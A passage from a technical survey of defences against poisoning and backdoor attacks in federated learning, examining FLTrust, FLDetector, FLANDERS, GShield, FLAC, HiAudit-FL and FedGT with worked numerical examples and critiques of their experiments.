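In the example, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3, a malicious update of −10 counts as 0.7, and the new result is 0.98. The proof covers at most 10% malicious clients. It also has a large constant, 4,000, which Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce. In their experiments, the rule performed well with 20% malicious clients.

Centred clipping may also suit a server that can't see individual updates. One step needs only a sum, whereas the median, the trimmed mean and Krum need each client's update, so Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation. But under secure aggregation the clients would have to clip their own updates, and a malicious client could skip this step unless the protocol checked for it.

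### When the server samples clients

These limits on the number of attackers apply to the clients sampled in each round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10 at random, the attackers will be a majority in about 0.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 98%. Krum's original condition, which allows at most 3 attackers among 10 clients, would fail in 11% of rounds.

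Larger samples make a malicious majority less likely. With 20 clients per round, the chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds drops to about 8%. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives a sample size sufficient for near-optimal training and shows that accuracy gains diminish above a threshold sample size. Otsuka and colleagues object that the required participation is too high for efficient communication, and that the method does not handle rounds in which attackers form a majority.

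The paper's own method, DeMoA, has the server store the latest momentum from every client. In each round, the server replaces the stored vectors of the sampled clients with new ones, shrinks the others slightly, and applies a robust rule to the whole set. If 20% of all clients are malicious, then 20% of the vectors the rule combines are malicious, even when attackers dominate the sample. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and 10% of clients taking part in each round, DeMoA had the best accuracy, and existing methods failed.

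This adds no communication, but the server has to store one vector per client, each as long as the model. A stored vector is a good substitute for a fresh one only if the client took part recently. If clients took part as rarely as in the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, most stored vectors would be hundreds of rounds old.

### FLTrust and its root data

The rules above compare clients only with one another, so they cannot survive a malicious majority. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root data, and in every round trains on it as a client would, which produces an update g₀. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update gᵢ and g₀, with negative values set to zero:

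TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The server then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

Suppose a model has two parameters and g₀ is (2, 0). Two honest clients send (3, 4) and (4, −3). Their scores are 0.6 and 0.8, and the combined update is (1.43, 0). If a malicious client also sends (−30, 40), which points partly backwards, its score is 0 and its update has no effect. If it sends (30, 40) instead, its score is 0.6, the server shortens its update from length 50 to length 2, and the combined update becomes (1.36, 0.48). The attacker can still change the direction of the combined update, but sending a longer update doesn't increase its influence.

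Cao and colleagues prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes one local training step per round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. It also assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, which is false when clients are non-IID. The bound grows with √(d/|D₀|), where d is the number of model parameters and |D₀| is the number of root examples, so it is weak for a model with a million parameters and 100 root examples.

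FLTrust did much better in experiments than this theory guarantees. With 100 root examples, its error on CIFAR-10 was 18% without an attack and 20% when 20% of clients mounted an adaptive attack designed against it. Plain averaging had an error of 16% without an attack. The trimmed mean's error rose from 24% to 72% under an attack designed for that rule. Depending on the dataset, FLTrust withstood the adaptive attack with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, and sometimes more. All clients took part in every round, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

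Labelling 100 images by hand takes little effort, and Google had employees type on Gboard to create clean data for its keyboard model. It is harder to make the root data resemble the clients' data, as it should, because the server cannot see what the clients hold. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch by overrepresenting one class in the CIFAR-10 root data. When that class made up 40% of the root data instead of the normal 10%, the error under the adaptive attack was 27%. At 60% it was 68%, and at 80% the model did no better than guessing even without an attacker. The root data must also be free of poison, so collecting it from the internet is risky.

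### Why backdoors can get through

Guarantees for robust aggregation limit only how far the combined update can be from the mean of the honest clients' updates, so the model may still learn a backdoor that requires a small change. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, open problem.

Cao and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 in which 20% of clients were malicious. These clients trained on images stamped with a pixel pattern and labelled "bird", then multiplied their updates by the number of clients. The attack succeeded on 96% of triggered images under both the trimmed mean and the median. Error on ordinary images was 22% with the trimmed mean and 25% with the median, about the same as without an attack.

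Such exaggerated updates can affect even a median. If 20 of 100 clients send extremely low values for a parameter, the median of all 100 falls at about the 38th percentile of the honest values. Making those low values more extreme doesn't move the median further, but the attackers still shift the parameter slightly in their chosen direction. They can do this to every parameter, and together these small changes can form a backdoor.

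Honest clients' training may do little to correct a backdoor, because they usually have no images with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues describe edge-case backdoors, which use inputs that hardly ever appear in honest data. The attacker can also limit the length of its update during training so that norm clipping leaves it unchanged. Another attack, Neurotoxin, alters parameters that honest clients rarely change, which makes the backdoor last longer after the attack ends.

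In the same CIFAR-10 test, Krum held the backdoor's success rate to 7%, but its error on ordinary images was 44%. FLTrust held the success rate to 2% with an error of 18%. That is a strong result, but this backdoor was not designed to evade FLTrust, and the adaptive attack that Cao and colleagues built was meant to raise overall error rather than plant a backdoor. A backdoor attacker has an easier task in one respect, because an update trained mostly on correctly labelled images may already point roughly the same way as the server's and earn a positive trust score.

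## FLDetector and FLANDERS: filtering clients by their own history

Most rules for robust aggregation keep no record of what a client sent in earlier rounds, but anomaly filters can use such a record. The server scores each client for suspicion, drops the most suspicious clients and combines the updates of the rest.

FLDetector and FLANDERS score a client by whether its update is consistent with its earlier ones. In principle, this suits non-IID data. A phone full of food photographs sends updates unlike those from other phones, but they may closely resemble its own earlier updates.

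### FLDetector: predicting the next update

*FLDetector* (2022) treats each update as a gradient, the slope of the client's error at the current model. When the model moves, the gradient changes by roughly the curvature of the error multiplied by the distance moved. The server can therefore predict client i's update in round t from the one before:

ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

Here w is the shared model and H, the Hessian, is a matrix of curvatures. The server can't compute H because it depends on the clients' data and would have a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. FLDetector instead estimates the effect of H with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that infers curvature from how the combined update changed as the model changed over recent rounds. It uses the same H for every client.

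Suppose the model has one parameter, the estimated curvature is 3, and the parameter has just moved from 1.0 to 0.7. An honest client sent 2.0 last round and sends 1.2 now. The prediction was 2.0 + 3 × (−0.3) = 1.1, so the error is 0.1. An attacker that reverses the sign of its honest update sent −2.0 and now sends −1.2. The prediction for this client was −2.9, so the error is 1.7. The attacker's update rose when the curvature implied that it should fall. (An attacker that subtracts the same amount from its honest update in every round would have an error of only 0.1, a weakness that attacks built to stay consistent over time exploit.)

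In each round, the server divides each client's error by the sum of all clients' errors. A client's suspicion score is its average share over the last ten rounds. Averaging reduces the effect of one unlucky round on an honest client's score, but it also makes an occasional attack harder to detect.

The server then uses the gap statistic to check whether the scores fall into separate groups. The statistic compares how tightly the scores cluster with how tightly randomly spread scores would. If a single group fits best, the server removes nobody. Otherwise, it splits the clients into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each score to the nearer of two group averages, and removes the clients in the group with the higher average score. The server doesn't need to know in advance how many clients are attackers.

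After removing clients, the server restarts training without them. This wastes all the earlier rounds, but continuing from the current model would preserve whatever the attackers had already planted in it.

The original tests of FLDetector used CIFAR-10 and two sets of handwritten characters, MNIST and FEMNIST. In these tests, 28% of clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. FLDetector detected the malicious clients accurately under several model-poisoning attacks. But when the server used plain averaging after filtering, a few missed attackers were enough for a backdoor to persist, so the server still needs a robust aggregation rule for the remaining clients.

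In later tests, however, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify attackers accurately, and attributed this to non-IID data. That paper promotes a competing approach, which traces the attackers after training, but its explanation is plausible because FLDetector uses one H for every client. In the example, an honest client whose unusual data gives a curvature of 7 instead of 3 would send about −0.1. Its error would be 1.2, closer to the sign-reversing attacker's 1.7 than to the ordinary client's 0.1, so k-means would probably group it with the attacker.

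### FLANDERS: forecasting all clients together

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, introduced FLANDERS, which replaces the curvature formula with a statistical forecast. The server arranges the clients' models in a matrix Θ, with one column per client and one row per parameter, and forecasts the next matrix from the last one:

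Θ̂(t) = A · Θ(t−1) · B

Matrix A describes how each parameter depends on the previous values of all the parameters, and matrix B describes how each client's model depends on the previous models of all the clients. The server chooses the A and B that would have best forecast recent rounds. It can solve for either matrix if it knows the other, so it alternates between them, up to 100 times. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so the experiments used a random sample of 500 parameters.

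A client's anomaly score is the squared distance between the model it sends and its forecast column:

s(c) = ‖θ(c) − θ̂(c)‖²

The server ranks the clients by this score, keeps the k clients with the lowest scores and passes their models to any aggregation rule. The first round has no history to forecast from, so Gabrielli and colleagues recommend starting with a robust rule such as Krum.

Before refitting A and B, the server replaces each rejected model in its records with an earlier model from the same client or with the current shared model. Without this step, an attacker that sent two similar poisoned models in a row would look predictable the second time. A client that returned to honest training would also look suspicious, because its new model would be far from its last poisoned one. FLANDERS rejects a model only for the current round, so a wrongly flagged client can contribute again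 in the next round.

The method depends on honest models being easier to predict than malicious ones. Gabrielli and colleagues tested this by training one honest and one malicious client on MNIST for 50 rounds and measuring how much each client's model in one round revealed about its model in the next. The honest client was significantly more predictable under all four attacks they tried. But comparing two clients can't show whether an honest client with rare data would be equally predictable.

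### Perfect detection, with help

The main experiments used 100 clients, all taking part in every round, and split the data among them with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attackers made up 20%, 60% or 80% of the clients. They added random noise, or used the "A Little Is Enough" attack or one of two attacks that search for the most damaging update. All four attacks were untargeted, so the results don't cover backdoors.

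With 60% or 80% of clients malicious, FLANDERS identified every attacker and excluded no honest client, on every dataset and under every attack. With 80% malicious, plain averaging alone gave 11% to 21% accuracy on MNIST. FLANDERS raised this to between 75% and 84%, compared with 86% for plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy from about 10% to 32% or 33%, though the model reached only 35% without an attack.

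With 20% of clients malicious, detection was again perfect except under OPT, one of the two search-based attacks. Under OPT, only 13% of the clients that FLANDERS removed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were attackers, worse than the 20% expected from choosing at random. On MNIST, the server removed 20 clients per round, about 17 of them honest on average, and left about 17 attackers in place. Attackers may have been easier to find when they were more numerous because OPT is designed to use more extreme updates when it controls many clients, on the assumption that they can overwhelm the aggregation rule.

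These figures depend on knowing the true number of honest clients, which a real server wouldn't know. Gabrielli and colleagues say FLANDERS needs no prior knowledge of the number of attackers, but in these experiments they set k, the number of clients kept, to the true number of honest clients. The filter only had to rank clients correctly, not decide how many to exclude. With no attackers, this setting keeps all 100 clients, so the attack-free test can't show how many honest clients the filter would exclude if the server had to choose k itself.

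Gabrielli and colleagues also tested FLDetector with the same information, and it did no better than chance. With 20% of clients malicious, between 18% and 22% of the clients it removed were attackers. But the simulator chose a new random set of malicious clients every round, while FLDetector was designed for attackers that stay the same and averages scores over many rounds (20 in this test). If every client is malicious in a fifth of the rounds, all clients have similar long-run averages, so FLDetector can't tell them apart. The result shows that FLDetector fails when attackers change from round to round, but not how the two methods compare when the same clients attack throughout.

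An attacker that can compute the forecast can also make FLANDERS filter out honest clients. When attackers knew which parameters the server had sampled and sent the forecast values for those parameters, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10% with FLANDERS and 25% with plain averaging alone.

### GShield and FLAC: other standards of comparison

A filter can instead compare a client with a general profile of honest updates, or with the other clients in the same round. GShield, which Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, proposed, builds a profile during an initial "safe" period of 5 to 15 rounds in which it assumes that nobody attacks. The server measures how similar the clients' updates to the last layer of the network are, using the cosine of the angle between them. It splits the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as typical. The mean μ and standard deviation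 σ of the similarities in that cluster, averaged over the safe rounds, define a bell curve. From then on, the server accepts client i only if its similarity simᵢ is close enough to the mean:

|simᵢ − μ| / σ ≤ z

If honest similarities followed this bell curve, a limit of z = 1.96 would reject 5% of honest updates. The curve also stays fixed after the safe period, but honest updates may become less alike as training progresses and random noise makes up more of each gradient.

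Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients, half of them taking part in each round. Between 5% and 25% of clients were malicious and relabelled one class as another. The main measure was source-class recall, the share of test examples from the relabelled class that the model still classified correctly. With 25% of clients malicious and five safe rounds, recall on CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network-traffic records, was 76.8% with GShield and below 0.3% with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME, another clustering defence. The advantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where GShield reached 92.3% and the others between 80.5% and 88.8%.

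All the attackers in these experiments waited until the safe period was over. An attacker present from the first round could influence the profile, and the server would have no reference for detecting the error. A longer safe period didn't always help. With 25% of clients malicious on CIC-Darknet2020, recall fell from 76.8% after five safe rounds to 62.3% after fifteen.

By contrast, FLAC, described in *A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), needs no safe period. The server compares every pair of clients in the current round, using both their models and the direction in which those models have recently changed. It joins the clients into a tree with the shortest total length, cuts the longest link and flags the tighter of the two resulting groups. It also runs DBSCAN to find dense clusters and flags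 the one with the highest variance. The server removes clients flagged by either method, unless they make up more than half of the total, and clips the remaining updates.

GShield treats the dense cluster of clients as honest, on the assumption that honest clients agree. FLAC's first step instead treats the tight group as suspect, because attackers share a goal while honest clients have different data. Which assumption is right depends on whether the honest clients' data or the attackers' methods vary more, and the server can't observe either directly.

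On eight time-series datasets, FLAC rejected more than 90% of attackers. Its two clustering steps caught partly different attackers. On a dataset of household electricity use, the tree identified 170 and DBSCAN 165, with 122 in common, for a total of 213. Catching most attackers didn't always restore the model's accuracy. On the FaceAll dataset, accuracy was 89.4% without an attack but 56.7% under attack with FLAC.

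On CIFAR-10, under a model-poisoning attack, accuracy was 85.4% with FLAC, 85.0% with the best competing defence and 45.0% with no defence. With no attack, it was 89.2%. Yuan and colleagues present FLAC as a backdoor defence but evaluate it by accuracy, not attack success rate, so these results can't show that it removes a backdoor.

### Thresholds and the exclusion of honest clients

Every filter has a threshold, even if an algorithm sets it. Suppose 100 clients include 10 attackers, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of the 90 honest clients, or 4.5 on average. If it also catches all 10 attackers, 31% of the clients it excludes are honest. If there is only one attacker among the 100, the same filter excludes about five honest clients to catch one attacker, and if there are no attackers, every client it excludes is honest.

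Lowering the false-positive rate means missing more attackers. Suppose honest clients' suspicion scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attackers' scores follow the same curve with mean 2. The ROC-AUC is then 0.92, which is a good detector by the standards of this field, but no threshold gives a comfortable result:

| Exclude clients scoring above | Honest clients excluded, of 90 | Attackers missed, of 10 |
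|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.645 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 6.9 |

The best threshold depends on the attack. A few missed attackers may do little harm if they only add noise and the server uses a robust aggregation rule, but they can be enough to maintain a backdoor. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often mistake honest clients for malicious ones, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. Mixing attacks can also hide attackers from a method such as FLDetector, which divides clients into only two groups. If some attackers have extremely high scores, subtler ones may be grouped with the honest clients.

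False positives also affect some honest clients more than others. If rare data raises an honest client's average score from 0 to 1.5, the middle threshold in the table excludes it 44% of the time, compared with 5% for an ordinary client. If five clients hold nearly all the examples of some unusual accent or disease, excluding them could leave the model unable to recognise it. As with a targeted attack, overall accuracy would barely change, because the test data contains so few such cases.

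The damage from wrongly excluding honest clients depends on how long each exclusion lasts. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of flagging each honest client in every test, and removes flagged clients permanently, it will have removed 64% of the honest clients after 20 tests. If it excludes them for only one round, as FLANDERS does, each round will be missing about 5% of the honest clients, and different ones each time. But if the errors come from the clients' data, they aren't independent, and even a filter with temporary exclusions may repeatedly exclude the same unusual clients.

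Clipping an update is gentler than rejecting it but can still suppress honest contributions. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, FLAC's accuracy under attack rose from 88.0% to 92.4% when Yuan and colleagues removed the clipping step. They suggest that clipping had cut out contributions from normal clients.

### Clients that take part rarely

Filtering by history works best when a few dozen or a few hundred clients, such as hospitals or banks, take part in nearly every round. FLANDERS forecasts only from the previous round, so it needs a client to take part in two consecutive rounds. If the server samples 10% of clients at random each round, only about one in ten of those sampled will also have taken part in the previous round. The Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 100 of 83,293 participants per round, so one such client would appear about every eight rounds.

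FLDetector would do no better there. A client must appear eleven times to yield ten prediction errors, which would take about 8,300 rounds. The model would also change so much between a client's first two appearances that a curvature estimate from recent rounds would poorly predict how the client's update should have changed. GShield is less affected because its profile describes honest updates in general rather than one client's past.

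Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS on MNIST with 10 clients, 2 of them malicious. Accuracy was 92% when all clients took part, 83% when half did and 75% when two did. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer clients in each round.

FLANDERS scores a client without recent history by the squared distance between the client's model and the current shared model, which is the squared size of its update. An honest client with rare data may get a high score because it needs to change the model a lot, while an attacker can get a low score by keeping its update small. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that with thousands or millions of clients, FLANDERS becomes a heuristic similar to Krum or Multi-Krum, with no particular advantage over other defences.

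## HiAudit-FL: choosing which clients to inspect

FLDetector, FLANDERS and similar filters apply the same check to every client in a round. *TrustFed* proposes HiAudit-FL, a system in which the server instead chooses which clients to check and saves a more thorough inspection for those that look suspicious. It dates from 2023, two years before Palit presented his own method as the first principled treatment of the defence as a POMDP.

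### A cheap check and a costly one

The model audit, the lightweight check, examines a client's uploaded model and labels the client honest or malicious. *TrustFed* doesn't specify a particular test and assumes that the label is wrong with probability q.

The more resource-intensive check, the parameter audit, requires a client to hand over its original training data and the intermediate parameters from its gradient descent. The server then repeats the training to check whether it produces the model the client sent. An earlier scheme audited every client this way in every round, while HiAudit-FL audits only suspicious clients.

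In each round, all clients train, and the server combines their models as usual and runs the lightweight check on some clients. Once there is strong enough evidence of who is malicious, the server halts training, runs the resource-intensive check on the suspects, removes those that fail and continues with the rest. Attackers can poison the shared model while the server is still gathering evidence. The server is supposed to switch to a clean model after removing the attackers, but *TrustFed* doesn't explain where that model comes from.

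Repeating the training exposes a client that multiplied its update by 100. It also exposes free-riders, which obtain the shared model by sending made-up updates instead of training. But a client that labels green cars as birds and then trains as instructed would pass, unless the server also examined the labels. *TrustFed* claims high accuracy for this check only against model poisoning and free-riding.

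### Active sequential hypothesis testing

A conventional statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test in which the experimenter decides after each observation whether to stop or collect another. Herman Chernoff later made the test active by letting the experimenter also choose which experiment to run next. *Policy Design for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing using Deep Learning* (Kartik, Sabir and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as finding the true hypothesis reliably with as few observations as possible.

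In HiAudit-FL, the hypotheses are the POMDP's 2^N possible hidden states. With five clients, for example, 00011 means that clients 4 and 5 are malicious and the others honest. An action is a choice of clients to check, which may be none or all of them, and the observations are the results. After each round of checks, the server multiplies its belief in each hypothesis by

(1 − q)^(number of results that agree with it) · q^(number that disagree)

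and rescales the beliefs so that they add up to one.

Suppose q is 0.1, all 32 hypotheses start out equally likely, and clients 4 and 5 both look malicious when the server checks them. The probability that both are malicious rises from 0.25 to 0.81. But the probability that only these two are malicious (hypothesis 00011) rises only from 0.03 to 0.10, because the server has no evidence about the other three clients.

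The server stops when its belief in one hypothesis exceeds a threshold η. If η is 0.8, it must check every client at least once, because an unchecked client leaves two hypotheses equally likely and neither can exceed 0.5. With five clients and q at 0.1, it needs at least nine checks, even if repeated checks of the same client always agree. In that case, checking four clients twice and the fifth once brings the belief to 0.86.

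Kartik and colleagues also bound how fast confidence in the true hypothesis can grow in the long run. The bound depends on how well the checks distinguish that hypothesis from its closest alternative. Here the closest alternatives differ in a single client, so the best long-run plan spreads checks evenly. With five clients and q at 0.1, the log-odds of the true list can then rise by about 0.35 per check on average.

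*TrustFed* gives a more optimistic accuracy of 1 − q^k for k checks of one client. That is the probability that at least one of the k results is right, and the server wouldn't know which one. With three checks and q at 0.1, the formula gives 99.9%, but a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. With ten checks and q at 0.5, the formula also gives 99.9%, even though each result is as likely to be wrong as right. The belief update doesn't use this formula, so the mistake doesn't affect the algorithm.

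Much of this design resembles earlier work on finding faulty sensors or machines. *Anomaly Detection Under Controlled Sensing Using Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same 2^N hypotheses and also learns which processes to observe. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (Joseph, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar stopping threshold and reward, but allows each process its own error rate. Its algorithms needed fewer observations when the hidden states depended on one another. A server might also need fewer observations if attackers usually came in groups, but it would have to replace the equal starting probabilities with ones that reflected the grouping.

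Listing every combination becomes impractical as the number of clients grows. *A Scalable Algorithm for Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Controlled Sensing* (Joseph, Gursoy and Varshney, 2021) avoids this by tracking one probability per process and checking one process at a time. HiAudit-FL could track one probability per client without losing anything, since its assumptions already make the clients independent.

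### Three costs

HiAudit-FL aims to minimise the sum of three costs:

- cheap checks: ν · (number of cheap checks)
- costly checks: ϱ · (number of training examples held by the suspects)
- attackers left in the system: ρ · Σₜ nₜ + K · n_T

Here ν is the computation needed for one lightweight check, and ϱ is the computation needed to repeat the training on one example. The number of attackers present in round t is nₜ, and T is the last round. The server pays each client an average reward of ρ per round, and any reward paid to an attacker is wasted. K is the loss of intellectual property when an attacker is still present at the end and keeps the finished model.

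The sum leaves out lower accuracy and backdoors, so it understates the harm of waiting. *TrustFed* also gives no values for ρ and K, and doesn't explain how to add payments and lost property to computing time.

The paper puts a light check at 100 to 200 processor cycles and an intensive one at 10,000 to 40,000 cycles per example. Each client holds 100 examples, so one intensive check requires as much computation as 5,000 to 40,000 light ones. The server could run a light check on all five clients in each of 1,000 rounds for at most a million cycles, the least that one intensive check can take. On these figures, choosing which clients get a light check saves almost no computation. But 200 cycles are far too few even to read a model with a million parameters, and the choice would matter if the light check took a realistic number of cycles.

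### How the learned policy chooses

The policy that picks clients is a diffusion model, a kind of neural network best known for generating images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. This one starts from 32 random numbers, one for each possible choice of clients. It revises them in five steps, using the server's current belief as input, and converts them to probabilities. The server then samples one choice using those probabilities.

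HiAudit-FL trains its policy by reinforcement learning because there are no examples of ideal audit choices to learn from, whereas an image generator can learn from real pictures with added noise. Two other networks estimate the long-run reward of each choice, and training uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation. The policy learns to favour choices with high estimates. Training runs in a simulator that randomly picks which clients are attackers for each run and generates check results with error rate q.

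The reward in each round is

r = ξ · [C(new belief) − C(old belief)] − (1 − ξ) · (number of clients checked)

where C measures confidence. It is the average log-odds of the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, and comes from Kartik and colleagues. The costly checks and the attackers left in the system don't enter the reward, although they are two of the three costs that the server is meant to minimise.

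The weight ξ is 0.4, which looks too low. With natural logarithms, C starts at −3.43 for 32 equally likely hypotheses and reaches 1.09 after the nine agreeing checks in the earlier example. This increase adds 0.4 × 4.52 ≈ 1.8 to the reward, and the checks subtract 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The server would get a higher reward, zero, by checking nobody until the simulator's limit on rounds ended the run. Either the simulation scaled the two terms in a way that *TrustFed* doesn't state, or the best policy under this reward is useless as a defence.

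### The simulation

The simulation had 5 clients, of which 1 to 4 were malicious. It compared the diffusion policy with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAC (soft actor-critic) and DRQN (deep recurrent Q-network), and with choosing clients at random. Each policy ran 100 times with each number of attackers. A run counted as a misjudgement if the server ended up labelling an honest client malicious or leaving an attacker in the system.

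| Malicious clients | Diffusion policy | SAC | DRQN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5% | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 9% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 of 5 | 9% | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 4 of 5 | 6% | 13% | 6% | 12% |

Over all 400 runs, the diffusion policy made 28 misjudgements, SAC 44, DRQN 42 and random choice 48. The diffusion policy is probably better than random choice, but 100 runs per policy are too few to establish this from any single row.

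Choosing clients at random does fairly well because the stopping rule largely determines accuracy. If the server's probabilities are right and it stops when its belief in the leading hypothesis reaches 0.8, that hypothesis is correct at least 80% of the time, regardless of how the server chose which clients to check. The resource-intensive check then clears most honest suspects, so the remaining errors are mainly missed attackers. A better policy should mostly shorten the search, but *TrustFed* doesn't report how many rounds any policy needed.

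SAC kept overhead low but checked the same group of clients in every round. If that group left anyone out, the server could never reach a threshold of 0.8 and would keep checking until the round limit. DRQN tended to check only a few clients at a time, which reduced computation per round but increased the total. For the diffusion policy, raising the threshold generally reduced misjudgements but increased overhead. The comparison included neither a simple rule, such as checking the client the server is least sure about, nor Chernoff's test, which Joseph, Zhong and colleagues compared with their own algorithms.

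With the low-overhead check alone, the server misjudged 35% to 40% of runs. *TrustFed* leaves q blank in its list of settings. If "alone" meant checking each client once, these rates would imply a q of 8% to 10%. Adding the high-overhead check for suspects kept misjudgements below 10% and cut total overhead by 6.1%, 23.9%, 32.3% and 36.1% as the number of attackers rose from one to four. Total overhead fell because the server removed attackers sooner, and each round they remain adds overhead.

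Running the resource-intensive check on every client was also accurate. Compared with that, HiAudit-FL used 53% fewer resources with one attacker, 32.5% fewer with two and 12% fewer with three, but slightly more with four. The number of suspects explains most of this pattern. With one attacker, the server can skip the check for four of the five clients, which should save 80%. With two it should save 60%, and with three 40%. The reported savings are 27 to 28 percentage points lower each time, so the rest of the process seems to use a little over a quarter of the resources needed to check every client.

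These results concern only the search for attackers. *TrustFed* doesn't name a training dataset or an attack, and it doesn't report model accuracy, so the simulation can't show whether HiAudit-FL protects a model from poisoning or backdoors. The simulation also didn't test a population with no attackers.

### Fixed clients and surrendered data

Assuming that a client's type never changes makes the server slow to notice a client that turns malicious later. With q at 0.1, each clean result divides the odds that a client is malicious by nine. If a client behaves well through ten checks and then attacks, ten suspicious results in a row only return the odds to where they started. Joseph, Gursoy and Varshney (2022), in *Temporal Detection of Anomalies via Actor-Critic Based Controlled Sensing*, study continuing surveillance, which is closer to the situation of a server whose clients may change.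 Their decision-maker monitors processes, can postpone checks, and raises an alert when the number of anomalies passes a threshold.

HiAudit-FL assumes that no client joins or leaves voluntarily. Like filtering by history, this suits a few hospitals or banks better than millions of phones. If a removed attacker returned under another name, the server would have no evidence against the new identity.

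With equal starting probabilities, the server assumes each client has a 50% chance of being malicious. One suspicious result then raises the probability to 90%. If only 5% of clients were malicious, the correct probability after the same result would be 32%. A server that starts from 50% would send many more honest clients for the more demanding check.

The intensive check requires an honest client to give up the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. The honest clients most likely to face it are those whose unusual data repeatedly triggers the lightweight check, such as a clinic that treats a rare disease. The intensive check can clear such a clinic, which a filter might keep excluding, but the clinic must first disclose its patients' records. The lightweight check also requires access to individual models, so HiAudit-FL can't run under ordinary secure aggregation.

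*Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (2024) proposes a scheme that lets anyone verify that training was carried out correctly while keeping gradients and models hidden from third parties. The scheme is designed to resist clients whose gradients point in the wrong direction, but as with FLTrust, this may not be enough to stop a backdoor.

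## FedGT: finding attackers when only group sums are visible

HiAudit-FL, FLDetector and FLANDERS need to see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides from the server. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise for small federations, such as a group of hospitals or banks. The server sees only the summed updates of several overlapping groups of clients, and uses the pattern of good and bad sums to infer which clients are probably malicious. The idea comes from group testing, which Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943. If a laboratory mixes blood samples from ten people and finds no infection in the mixture, it has cleared all ten with one test.

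### An example with four clients

Suppose exactly one of four clients is malicious, and the server tests the groups {1,2} and {1,3}. A perfect test is positive whenever the group contains the attacker:

| Attacker | Test of {1,2} | Test of {1,3} |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | positive | positive |
| Client 2 | positive | negative |
| Client 3 | negative | positive |
| Client 4 | negative | negative |

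Each possible attacker gives a different pattern, so two tests are enough to find the attacker, even if it is client 4, which is in neither group.

The server still can't work out any single update. Let the updates be x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. The server knows x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃ and perhaps also the total of all four. Adding the same amount to x₁ and x₄ and subtracting it from x₂ and x₃ would leave all three sums unchanged. The server can work out some differences, such as x₂ − x₃.

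This protection fails if the server removes the attacker and asks for a new sum in the same round. Suppose the tests flag client 2, and the server requests the sum of the other three updates. Subtracting x₁ + x₃ from that sum leaves x₄. If the server also has the total, it can recover all four updates. It should therefore wait until the next round, when the clients have trained again and have new updates.

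Now suppose client 2 is the attacker but one test is wrong. If the test of {1,3} gives a false alarm, both results are positive and the server excludes client 1. If the test of {1,2} misses the attacker, both results are negative and the server excludes client 4. In either case, the server removes an honest client and keeps the attacker. It cannot detect the error, because every possible pattern of results matches one of the clients.

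Suppose one of four clients is the attacker, with each equally likely at first, and each test is wrong 5% of the time. If the test is positive for {1,2} and negative for {1,3}, the probability that client 2 is the attacker is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The probability is 4.75% each for clients 1 and 4, and 0.25% for client 3. If each test were wrong 20% of the time, the probability for client 2 would be only 64%.

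More tests can reveal errors, but the wrong choice of groups exposes clients. If the server adds the group {2,3}, a correct set of results always contains an even number of positives, so one wrong test gives an odd number and reveals the error. But the server can then calculate

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃) − (x₂ + x₃) = 2x₁

and read client 1's update. The four groups {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} would also reveal a single error, without exposing anyone. They require four secure sums instead of two.

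### How FedGT finds suspects

FedGT's main experiments used 15 clients in 8 overlapping groups of 4, so each client belonged to about two groups on average. Xhemrishi and colleagues took the grouping from an error-correcting code, a scheme that lets a receiver repair errors in a message. Each group needs its own secure sum because, as *Poison to Detect* (2025) explains, pairwise masks cancel only over the full set of participants. The clients therefore send 32 masked updates instead of 15, which roughly doubles the communication in that round.

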